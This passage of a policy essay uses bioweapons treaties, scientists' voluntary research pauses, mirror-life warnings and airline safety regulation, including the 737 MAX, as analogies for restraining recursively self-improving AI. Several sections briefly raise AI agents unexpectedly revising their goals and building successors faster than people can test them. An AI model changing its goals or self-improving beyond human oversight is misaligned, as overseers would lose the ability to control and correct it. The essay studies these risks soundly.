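In March 1990, the United States and Britain asked Moscow to stop its biological weapons programme, and they repeated the request as many as fifteen times over the next year and a half. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, denied to President Bush and Prime Minister Thatcher that the programme existed, but Leitenberg cites Politburo papers showing that Gorbachev knew about it. Leitenberg adds that Soviet military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev too, and that by then he was losing control of the country and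 had sided with hardliners in the Kremlin.

Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted the programme in 1992 and promised to abolish it, but he left the officials who had run it in their jobs. That September, after more defections, Russia agreed to let American and British experts into its military laboratories, but its negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996. Western aid helped turn Biopreparat's institutes to civilian work, which also let foreigners see inside them. The three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014, when Leitenberg testified, and he concluded that nobody outside could tell whether their weapons work had stopped.

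### Did Moscow think the Americans were cheating too?

Some Soviet scientists believed they were only keeping up with the United States. Alibek later wrote that he had been sure of this until December 1991, when he toured American sites with a Soviet delegation and found abandoned buildings and ordinary medical research.

American agencies had encouraged the belief. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed the Soviet Union false information about chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. The White House found out in early 1971, and the deception ended by mid-year, months before the Soviet leaders approved the expansion of their own programme.

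Leitenberg doubts that the deception made a difference, although the timing suggests it did. It does not appear in the Central Committee papers he obtained, the officials and scientists he interviewed gave him no reason to think it had mattered, and Soviet intelligence never found any place where the Americans could have been doing the work. The papers are limited evidence, since they date from 1986 to 1992 and cannot show what Brezhnev's circle believed in 1971. A better reason for doubt is that the Soviet Union had been accusing the United States of germ warfare since 1949 and had invented every accusation, which it would hardly have needed to do if it had real evidence.

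Domestic politics probably explains more. Leitenberg attributes the programme's survival to a few senior scientists, a directorate of the general staff and officials of the military-industrial commission, which managed arms production. The scientists wanted money for molecular genetics, in which the Soviet Union had fallen badly behind, and weapons work was the surest way to get it. This resembles Sagan's model, in which nuclear programmes serve the people who run them. Fear of American cheating may have made the programme easier to justify. If so, the lack of inspectors also hurt the United States, which had stopped its own programme but had no good way to prove it.

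### Iraq and Aum Shinrikyo

Iraq signed the convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until after its defeat in the Gulf War in 1991. By then it had produced thousands of litres of anthrax and botulinum toxin and loaded some of it into bombs and missile warheads. Saddam Hussein never used these weapons. They were crude, with warheads that burst on impact, which would have destroyed much of the contents and spread the rest badly. He also had to fear American or Israeli retaliation.

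After the Gulf War, UN inspectors with far wider powers than any treaty gives exposed Iraq's programme. They learned that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, many times what its hospitals could use. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had made biological agents, and the next month, after Saddam's son-in-law defected, that it had put them into weapons. The inspectors demolished its main production plant in 1996. They could impose this restraint only because Iraq had lost the war.

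Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, had money, trained scientists and no interest in restraint. In 1993 its members sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo. Neighbours complained of the smell, but nobody fell ill, because the cult had used a harmless strain meant for vaccinating animals. Its attempts with botulinum toxin also failed. It then turned to the nerve gas sarin and killed 13 people with it on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The cult's biological attacks failed only because the work was difficult, and such work tends to get easier as knowledge spreads.

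### The failed protocol and the convention in 2026

The Soviet and Iraqi cases persuaded many governments that the convention needed inspectors. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol, an addition to the treaty, under which countries would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept occasional visits to them, and face an investigation if another member suspected a violation. The United States rejected the protocol in July 2001, when the text was nearly complete. American officials argued that visits would not catch a determined cheat and would risk exposing commercial and biodefence secrets. The other members could have gone ahead without the United States but did not, and the talks collapsed at the end of the year.

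The first objection is partly right, because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same tanks, and the staff can clean them before a visitor arrives. But when British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, they saw chambers for testing clouds of germs and heard explanations that made little sense, and they left more convinced that Pasechnik was telling the truth. Such visits would make a violation harder to hide, though they may not prove one.

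Members took up the question again in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. By the end of its August 2026 session, delegates had agreed on 93.5 percent of the draft report, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That figure overstates the progress, because every country has to approve the whole text before any of it counts. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States has questioned wording about "legally-binding" verification. Even if every country approved the text, it would create an advisory body on science, another on international cooperation, and a new group to continue discussing verification, so inspectors would still be years away. The last session opened on 7 December 2026, and a conference of all members is due to consider the results in 2027. The Brussels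 Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, reminded delegates that day that the convention still has no way to verify compliance.

Accusations therefore come mainly from national governments. In its annual compliance report, the State Department (2025) assesses whether China, North Korea, Iran and Russia are complying with the convention. It concludes that North Korea has a "dedicated, national-level offensive" programme, as quoted in Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025). It also says that China's military continued research with possible weapons uses in 2024, partly with the help of AI, and that China has not disclosed details of its past work on ricin, anthrax and plague, according to The Washington Times (2025). These findings deserve attention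 but not complete trust, because American intelligence underestimated the Soviet programme by a factor of ten and in 2003 described Iraqi mobile germ laboratories that did not exist.

### Why most countries abstain

Despite all this, very few countries seem to have biological weapons, and no government is known to have used them on a battlefield since 1945. CBW Events gives the convention a major part of the credit.

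The simplest explanation is that biological weapons are not very useful. They act slowly, they are hard to control, and they deter nobody if their owner has to keep them secret. This fits the American decision to give them up, and probably the much larger number of countries that never started a program. It fits less well with the results of the Pacific trials, or with the 65,000 people the Soviet Union employed in its program.

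Another explanation is moral, since most people find deliberately spreading disease especially repugnant. Governments had already banned its use in war in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, though Japan still spread plague in Chinese cities during the Second World War. The taboo clearly exists, since no country today admits to having biological weapons or claims a right to them, but in the Soviet Union its main effect was to make the programme secret. The taboo may do more to discourage undecided governments, because a secret programme costs more and a defector can expose it at any time.

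Nuclear weapons may also have made biological weapons unnecessary for some countries, but they don't explain the whole pattern. Britain dropped its offensive biological programme in the 1950s, soon after it tested an atomic bomb, and Nixon made the connection explicit in his reply to Safire. But the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads when it expanded its biological programme, and South Africa ran a secret chemical and biological programme in the 1980s while it was building atomic bombs. Nor do nuclear weapons explain the restraint of the roughly 180 countries that have none, many of which should have wanted biological weapons if they were a good substitute.

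The low military value of biological weapons seems to be the main reason the ban held where it did, and having nuclear weapons made it easier for the United States and Britain to give them up. This somewhat supports the claim that nobody will deliberately build an AI that chooses its own goals, because that claim also assumes such an AI would be of little use. But governments can disagree about what is useful. Within about two years of each other, the American and Soviet governments considered much the same weapon, and the United States decided it was not worth having while the Soviet Union built a new industry around it.

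## Have scientists managed to stop a line of research by agreement?

Biologists have several times agreed to stop experiments they wanted to do, without a treaty or law requiring it. Most were worried about accidents in useful research and had no wish to build weapons. This makes their agreements a closer comparison than arms control for recursive self-improvement, which companies want for its benefits, and for goal revision that emerges as a side effect.

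### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg made some with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in laboratory animals. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, a colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg put off further experiments because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe.

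Other scientists carried on, and by the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where it worked. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger, and the academy turned to Berg.

*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), an open letter in *Science* from Berg, Cohen, Boyer and eight others, asked scientists worldwide to put off experiments that would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The pause was to last until scientists had assessed the hazards or learned to contain them. The signatories admitted that they had little evidence of danger, and they were halting their own work too.

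Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, writes that scientists everywhere observed the pause, although nobody could enforce it. He can only have known this about scientists who worked openly, and the Soviet weapons programme was secretly taking up molecular genetics at about the same time.

About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended letting most of the work resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. Precautions would be strictest at the start and change as scientists learned more. A few experiments, such as copying genes from the most dangerous germs, would remain off limits.

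In July 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines that ranked laboratories from P1, with standard precautions, to P4, with airlocks and showers. The guidelines also ranked the bacteria, and some experiments required a strain so weak that only about one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

The pause had lasted seven months, and the letter had promised a meeting early in 1975, so scientists gave up little by waiting. Afterwards the NIH, which funded the vast majority of the work, could withhold money from anyone who ignored its guidelines. There was nothing to sell yet. The danger also turned out to be small. Berg counts hundreds of millions of experiments with no documented harm to public health, and the NIH relaxed its rules within a few years. Asilomar was therefore not a test of whether scientists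 would permanently give up something valuable.

Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists at Asilomar "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha quote him in *CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, and argue that the people who wrote the recommendations stood to gain the most from permissive rules. The organisers kept ethics and biological weapons off the agenda, and nobody from the developing world took part. Participants also didn't consider what would happen when companies deliberately released modified organisms, which later caused bitter disputes over genetically modified crops.

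Berg replies that more than a tenth of the participants were journalists, who were free to report and criticise what they heard. He adds that the risk to health was urgent, while modified crops and gene therapy were still far off, and that scientists earned the public's trust by warning about their own work. This is a fair defence of the agenda, but the journalists had no say in the decisions they reported.

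In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to hold off on the riskier experiments while a panel of residents studied them. The panel decided that the work could go ahead with some extra safeguards, so scientists probably had less to fear from the public than they thought.

### Altered flu viruses

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infects people, but more than half of those with confirmed infections had died. The researchers wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics feared that an altered virus would escape or that somebody would copy it.

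In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on work that could make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. They later extended it to about a year. The pause was voluntary, and Fouchier's and Kawaoka's teams still published their results in mid-2012. In January 2013 the researchers declared the pause over in countries that had settled their safety rules.

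The US government imposed the next pause itself. In 2014 one federal laboratory accidentally exposed dozens of workers to anthrax, and another sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. That October the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing such experiments one by one.

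Experts disagreed widely about the risk. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that a laboratory working on such flu viruses had a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of starting a pandemic each year. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have about a 1 to 10 percent chance of starting one. Fouchier thought the risk was far smaller. Either way, the risk was a clear externality, because the researchers would get the credit for a discovery while the whole world would suffer from an escape.

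In May 2025 President Trump ordered another funding pause, on a wider range of "dangerous gain-of-function research" (experiments that make germs more harmful). He gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, and they missed the deadline. That summer the NIH suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis. Like the 2014 pause, this one works by withholding federal money, so it can't stop a company or a foreign government that pays for its own experiments. In the same order, however, Trump asked for a plan to cover privately funded work.

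### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that later generations inherit the change. CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for cutting DNA, made it a practical possibility after 2012. In March 2015 a group that included Berg proposed a worldwide moratorium. UNESCO's bioethics committee opposed "modifications for descendants" that October (UN News, 2015). An international summit in December concluded that it would be irresponsible to go ahead before the technique was safe and society broadly agreed to it, but enforcement was up to each country.

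In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells, although doctors already had a safe way to keep a father's HIV from infecting his children. Scientists around the world condemned him, apparently to his surprise. In December 2019 a Chinese court found that he had forged ethics documents and sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

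Near-unanimous opposition among experts did not stop He Jiankui, and a third edited child had been born by the time the court punished him. His sentence may have deterred imitators, since nobody announced another edited baby over the next several years, but it couldn't undo the experiment. That limit matters far more for a technology where a single success could cause the harm than it does for most crimes.

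In 2025 two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, announced that they would work towards editing embryos to prevent inherited disease. Preventive raised about $30 million and said it would first study whether this could be done safely. The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive had considered working in the United Arab Emirates, because American law stops the drug regulator from considering a trial. But the trade association for established gene therapy companies joined two scientific societies in May 2025 in calling for a ten-year moratorium, perhaps partly because a scandal over edited babies could hurt its members' business of treating patients.

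Berg had expected something like this. In 2004 he doubted that another Asilomar could settle disputes involving economic interests and deeply held values. In a 2008 essay quoted by Portside, he warned that once company scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late" to agree on rules. That seems too pessimistic for embryo editing, since many countries ban it and the start-ups are small. But unlike the scientists of 1974, the start-ups have investors to satisfy.

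### Mirror life

Voluntary pauses have worked best for gaining time to write rules, in fields with few funders and no expected profits. They have been poor at stopping a single determined person. Mirror life research has few funders and no expected profits, and scientists called for restraint at least a decade before anyone was likely to be able to make a mirror organism.

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA with right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have the reversed form of every such molecule. Some researchers wanted to make one out of curiosity, or to produce mirror-image drugs, which tend to last longer in the body. The US National Science Foundation awarded two grants in 2019 for work towards mirror cells, according to the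 Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*.

In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards mirror life, warned in Science against creating it. Two of them explained in Think Global Health that immune systems recognise and destroy germs largely by the shape of their molecules, and that many of these defences would not fit a mirror bacterium, much as a left hand does not fit a right-handed glove. For the same reason, the viruses and amoebae that control ordinary bacteria would have trouble attacking a mirror one. A mirror bacterium might therefore spread through soil and water and cause fatal infections in people, animals and possibly plants.

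A mirror bacterium could not digest most of the food in a world of ordinary life, but it might not starve. Some nutrients have no left- or right-handed form, and common bacteria such as *E. coli* can live on some of them. Scientists could design a mirror bacterium to depend on a nutrient found only in the laboratory, but somebody with moderate training could then remove that safeguard.

The biochemist David Perrin does not accept the warning. Quoted in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, he notes that short mirror-image proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should still work. He expects drug-resistant germs to be far more dangerous. His points are a good reason to study mirror molecules further, which scientists can do without making a mirror bacterium. The case for making one remains weak, because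 the damage might be permanent if he is wrong.

Scientists responded quickly. After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have confirmed they will not pay for attempts to create it. This promise was fairly easy to make, since the field was small and, according to *Biological risk from the mirror world*, lightly funded.

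Support for a formal ban is weaker. In a survey of professionals reported in the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with ‘Mirror Life’*, 27 percent wanted to prohibit research aimed at creating mirror organisms, 31 percent opposed a ban and 42 percent were unsure. But 80 percent thought governments should already be considering rules.

Governments have moved more slowly. The UN Scientific Advisory Board said in March 2026 that international safeguards should be in place well before mirror life becomes possible. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had proposed a code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders as a step towards stronger government action. The National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) found that existing oversight is not yet designed to address the questions mirror life raises. A ban under the Biological Weapons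 Convention and legal limits on selling long pieces of mirror DNA were still ideas in 2026.

So far, the restraint depends mostly on scientists' word. BBC Science Focus knew of no group actively trying to make a mirror organism. But *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, reports that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell. Kalra and colleagues think someone might try because they doubt the danger, believe they can control it or want a weapon. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports that researchers may now have a way to detect mirror life, though Kalra and colleagues warn that by the time the first organism exists, it may already be impossible to contain.

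They recommend that the United States promise never to make mirror life, even if it suspects another country is trying to, and work with China on a shared understanding of the risks. The promise would resemble Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons. If a rival made a mirror bacterium, having one too would not protect the United States.

Sebastian Oehm, who co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, points out that mirror molecules are useful and not very dangerous, unlike mirror bacteria, which are very dangerous and have little use. Scientists can therefore give up the bacteria and still develop drugs from mirror molecules. Similarly, developers could give up AI designed to choose its own goals, if Drexler is right that stable services can do the same work. Recursive self-improvement is a harder case, because the faster progress companies want from it is also a large part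 of the danger.

Even with mirror life, scientists disagree about where to stop. The next big step might be a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the structure that builds a cell's proteins. It could make mirror drugs easier to produce, but it would also bring a mirror bacterium much closer. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, would rather nobody made a mirror ribosome, though he could accept one that was never put into a cell. Oehm wants to draw the line well before the final step, so that a small violation would not be a catastrophe. He warns that ordinary research has already begun to eliminate some of the places where scientists could draw it.

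## Did the market or the regulator make flying safe?

Aircraft makers want to sell planes that don't crash, much as AI developers want capable agents that don't revise their goals in unintended ways. Restraint in aviation therefore means keeping a plane on the ground until it is safe enough. Airlines now have a very good safety record, and it matters a great deal whether companies achieved it out of self-interest or because regulators made them.

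Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra's *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024) puts a passenger's risk of dying on a commercial flight at about 1 in 350,000 from 1968 to 1977, and 1 in 13.7 million from 2018 to 2022. Deaths have since risen. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, counted 72 in 2023 and 296 in 2024 (ICAO, 2025), and 387 in 2025 in its July 2026 figures. But ICAO also found that fatal accidents fell from ten to four in 2025. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, 260 of that year's deaths came from the crash of an Air India Boeing 787 at Ahmedabad in June.

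Airlines carried nearly 5 billion passengers in 2025, so even in that bad year a passenger's risk of being killed was about 1 in 13 million. The airlines' trade association counts a somewhat different set of flights and reports eight fatal accidents and 394 deaths on board (IATA, 2026). Because a single crash can double a year's total, averages over several years are more informative. There was one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights from 2012 to 2016, and one for every 5.6 million from 2021 to 2025.

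### How regulators approve an aircraft

A manufacturer can't put a new airliner into service until a regulator issues a type certificate for the design. In the United States the regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The manufacturer and the regulator first agree on which rules apply, and the manufacturer then uses calculations, ground tests and flight tests to show that the design meets them. For example, the wings have to survive one and a half times the greatest load engineers expect in service. The regulator also approves the factory and certifies each finished plane. If a problem appears later, the regulator can order airlines to fix every plane of that type or stop flying them.

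American rules say that a failure that would bring down the plane must be "extremely improbable", which the FAA's guidance interprets as no more than about one in a billion flight hours. Engineers got this number from past accidents. There had been roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of these came from failures in the aircraft's systems. They assumed that a plane might have 100 different failures that could each destroy it, and divided the risk among them:

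(1/1,000,000 × 1/10) ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The target therefore applies to each kind of failure separately, and the plane as a whole is allowed a higher risk.

No manufacturer could test a plane for that long. A hundred planes flying day and night would take more than 1,100 years to complete a billion hours. Manufacturers instead test the parts and calculate how often they would fail together. If two systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the plane needs only one of them, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This holds only if the failures are independent, and a fire or a shared software error could disable both systems at once.

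### Learning from crashes and near misses

Under ICAO's rules, the country where a plane crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed, built and operated the plane can take part. The purpose is to prevent another crash, not to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates. It has been fully independent of the regulator, the FAA, since 1975, so it can criticise the FAA, but it can only recommend changes. By law, nobody can use its conclusions about the cause of a crash as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which gives companies less reason to withhold information. Investigations are often slow, and AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* says the airline association worries that the delays hold back safety improvements.

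People in aviation can learn the same lessons from near misses, without anyone dying, as long as the near misses are reported. In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner misunderstood an instruction about when to descend and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. Partly in response, the government set up a confidential reporting system in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the reports. The FAA generally doesn't penalise people for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days.

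Somebody still has to act on the reports. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then found records showing that helicopters and airliners had come very close to each other near the same airport 85 times in a little over three years. The FAA had this data but had not moved the helicopter route.

ICAO's standards cover 193 countries, and its auditors check whether each government has the laws, inspectors and expertise to enforce them. ICAO reports an average score of 69 percent, and governments do especially badly at resolving the safety problems they have identified. ICAO can't fine anyone, but the United States and the European Union can refuse flights from airlines or countries that they consider unsafe. Airlines may therefore lose their most valuable routes if their government neglects safety.

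### How much would the market have done on its own?

The economist Ian Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, describes an airline's choice of safety with a simple formula. *S* is the probability that a flight avoids a crash, *e*(*S*) is what the airline spends per flight to achieve that probability, and *D* is what a crash would cost the airline. The expected cost of safety per flight is then:

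e(S) + (1 − S)D

An airline that only wanted to minimise this cost would improve safety until the next improvement cost more than it saved in expected crash costs. But *D* includes only the airline's own losses, such as the plane, compensation and lost business. The deaths of passengers and people on the ground count only as far as courts, insurers or customers make the airline pay for them.

Savage argues that passengers mostly can't tell which airlines are safer, because crashes are so rare that even professionals struggle to rank the major ones. Airlines would therefore have trouble charging for extra safety, even if passengers might be willing to pay for it. They could also cut safety spending and save money for years before anything went wrong, and an airline close to bankruptcy might not expect to be around to pay for a crash.

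In a 1978 survey that Savage cites, people dreaded commercial aviation more than any of the other 29 risks on the list, including handguns and motorcycles. After crashes in Taiwan, the airline involved lost about 22 percent of its monthly traffic for two and a half months, and its rivals temporarily lost about 5 percent. Airlines therefore have some interest in their competitors' safety, which may help explain why they accept common rules.

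American customers seem to have been more forgiving. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) compared the number of passengers airlines carried after a crash with an estimate of how many they would have carried without one. They found little or no effect before 1978, when the United States stopped controlling fares and routes, and only weak signs of one afterwards. Savage puts the loss at 10 to 15 percent of one month's traffic. Airlines also lost stock market value, but very little compared with the total cost of a crash to society. Moses and Savage, in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, give the average loss as $4.5 million, while the economist Nancy Rose gives $12 million in 1990 dollars. If a crash killed 100 people and each life was valued at just $1 million, the deaths alone would cost $100 million.

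*Crisis in the Cockpit?* (1989), by Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney, compared the share prices of airlines that had caused their crashes, for example through pilot error, with those of airlines that had not. Airlines at fault lost roughly 2 percent of their value, while the others had no statistically significant loss. Higher insurance premiums explained a little under half of the loss, and Mitchell and Maloney attributed the rest to damaged reputation. So investors punish careless airlines, though not severely.

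Manufacturers also lose money after crashes. Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, found an average loss of $21.3 million in market value after fatal crashes that raised doubts about the aircraft's structure, and argued that regulation and lawsuits could not explain all of it. But Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, attributed the large movements they found in airline shares after accidents to short-term trading, and concluded that the movements gave airlines no direct reason to be safer. All these studies are hard to interpret because a share price reflects everything investors expect, including what regulators and courts will do.

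Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) compares the finances of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their accident rates, allowing for other differences between them. Less profitable airlines had more accidents and incidents, and the link was strongest among the smaller of these airlines. This fits the worry that companies short of money cut back on safety, but bad management could also cause both the financial losses and the accidents.

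Deregulation in 1978 exposed airlines to much fiercer price competition, but it did not cause a rise in deaths. Savage (1999) found that the fatality rate on jet airlines continued its long decline, although the accident rate had stayed level since 1980. *An Unfortunate Pattern Observed in U.S. Domestic Jet Accidents* found no trend in the risk of death on established American airlines between 1975 and 1989. But Congress had deregulated only fares and routes, and the FAA's safety rules stayed in force. The experience shows that competition and safety can coexist under a strict regulator, but not what would have happened without one.

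### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 the European manufacturer Airbus launched a version of its A320 with more efficient engines. The following year American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, prepared to order hundreds of the new planes. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but quickly decided to put new engines on the 737, a design first certified in 1967. Reusing the old design saved years and let Boeing promise airlines that their 737 pilots would not need expensive simulator training. Boeing agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if its pilots did need that training.

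The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed it back down. In the original design, MCAS would act only at high speed and needed signals from two kinds of sensor. Boeing later extended it to lower speeds, let it move the tail about four times as far, and made it depend on a single sensor that measured the angle of the wings to the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing assumed in its analysis that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds, but it had left MCAS out of their manuals.

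Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. The FAA had delegated such work in some form for decades because it could not afford to hire enough specialists to check everything itself. But these employees depended on Boeing for their pay and promotion, and in a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of respondents reported undue pressure. Two other Boeing employees misled the FAA about the changes to MCAS, according to the charge that Boeing later accepted.

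On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX led MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times. The plane crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The same plane had nearly crashed the day before. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped the crew switch off the motor that was moving the tail, but the crew's report didn't mention this, and the plane flew again the next morning.

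The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the design could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency warned pilots and let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people. China grounded the plane the next day, and the United States did so on 13 March, after most other major regulators had. The plane did not carry American passengers again until December 2020.

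The crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion in compensation to airlines, extra production costs and other expenses, far more than a second sensor would have cost. But much of that came from the grounding. Airlines demanded compensation because regulators would not let them fly planes they had bought, and Boeing had to store hundreds of planes it could not deliver. Airlines could not easily punish Boeing by switching suppliers, because Airbus was the only other maker of large airliners and had sold its production years ahead. Without the grounding, the market penalty would probably have been much smaller.

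Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares two sensors, normally acts only once and can't overpower the pilots. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA more about critical systems and gave the agency more control over the company employees who act on its behalf. A writer for the Cato Institute had warned that excessive regulation after the crashes could raise fares and push people onto the roads, where 36,560 Americans had died in one year. This is a reasonable objection to expensive rules that achieve little, but using one more sensor would hardly have raised fares enough to stop many people flying.

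The reforms did not solve all of Boeing's problems. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it. The FAA limited Boeing's production, but in September 2025 it allowed the company to resume certifying some of its own finished planes.

The Justice Department charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiring to defraud the government, but agreed not to prosecute if the company paid $2.5 billion and improved its compliance. According to the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the department decided in May 2024 that Boeing had broken this agreement, and the judge did not approve the plea deal that followed. In 2025, the government agreed to drop the case if Boeing paid or invested another $1.1 billion, and let the company choose a compliance consultant instead of accepting an independent monitor (Fortune,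 2025).

Judge Reed O'Connor wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" but that he had no authority to reject it (Insurance Journal, 2026). The appeals court upheld his decision on 31 March 2026 and refused in May to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). No executive went to prison, and a jury acquitted the only employee prosecutors tried.

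Civil lawsuits brought more. Boeing accepted full responsibility in court for the Ethiopian crash, according to Finn's *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). In August 2026 a Chicago jury awarded one victim's family $29 million (CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim’s family*, 2026). Investors who accuse Boeing of hiding safety problems have had less success. In July an appeals court ruled that they had not met the standard for suing as a group, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case*.

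Paying $29 million for each of the 346 deaths would cost Boeing about $10 billion, which a company of its size could survive. Liability can therefore give an aircraft maker a real incentive to be careful. But Boeing already had that incentive, along with a valuable reputation, when it designed MCAS, and neither was enough. Its decision-makers underestimated the danger and were rushing to catch up with a rival. Developers racing to build self-improving AI could easily make the same mistake, and so could a company that dismissed early signs that its agents were changing their goals.

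### Why aircraft are more reliable than tests can prove

In *Rational Accidents* (2024), the sociologist John Downer argues that no amount of testing and calculation can establish that a new design will fail catastrophically only once in a billion hours. Tests always simplify the world. Engineers fire dead birds into running engines, for example, but they have to choose the number, size and speed of the birds, and real flocks don't always match those choices. Calculations also rest on assumptions that could be wrong, such as that backup systems fail independently.

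A risk calculation can be far off, as Boeing's was for the 787's batteries. Boeing predicted that they would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013 it happened twice within two weeks, when the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. Nobody died, and regulators grounded the plane until Boeing redesigned the battery installation.

Downer argues that airliners are reliable because manufacturers change designs slowly and correct the flaws that appear over enormous numbers of flying hours. On this view, engineers can trust today's designs largely because earlier versions failed. One of his examples is an Aloha Airlines 737 that lost a large section of its cabin roof in 1988. Engineers had expected any crack in the skin to open a small flap that would let the air out safely. Instead, many tiny cracks joined up and the roof tore away, killing a flight attendant.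 Regulators and manufacturers then changed how they inspected and repaired ageing aircraft.

The 787 is also the best counterexample to his argument. It was the first large airliner with a fuselage made mostly of carbon fibre composite, a big change from aluminium, and it flew for more than 13 years without a fatal crash. But manufacturers had already used composites in smaller parts for decades, so the change was less sudden than it looked.

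If Downer is right, recursively self-improving AI would lack much of what makes aviation safe. Each new AI could differ from the last in ways nobody had designed or fully understood, and it might build its own successor before people had much experience using it. Years of safe operation would then be evidence about systems no longer in use.

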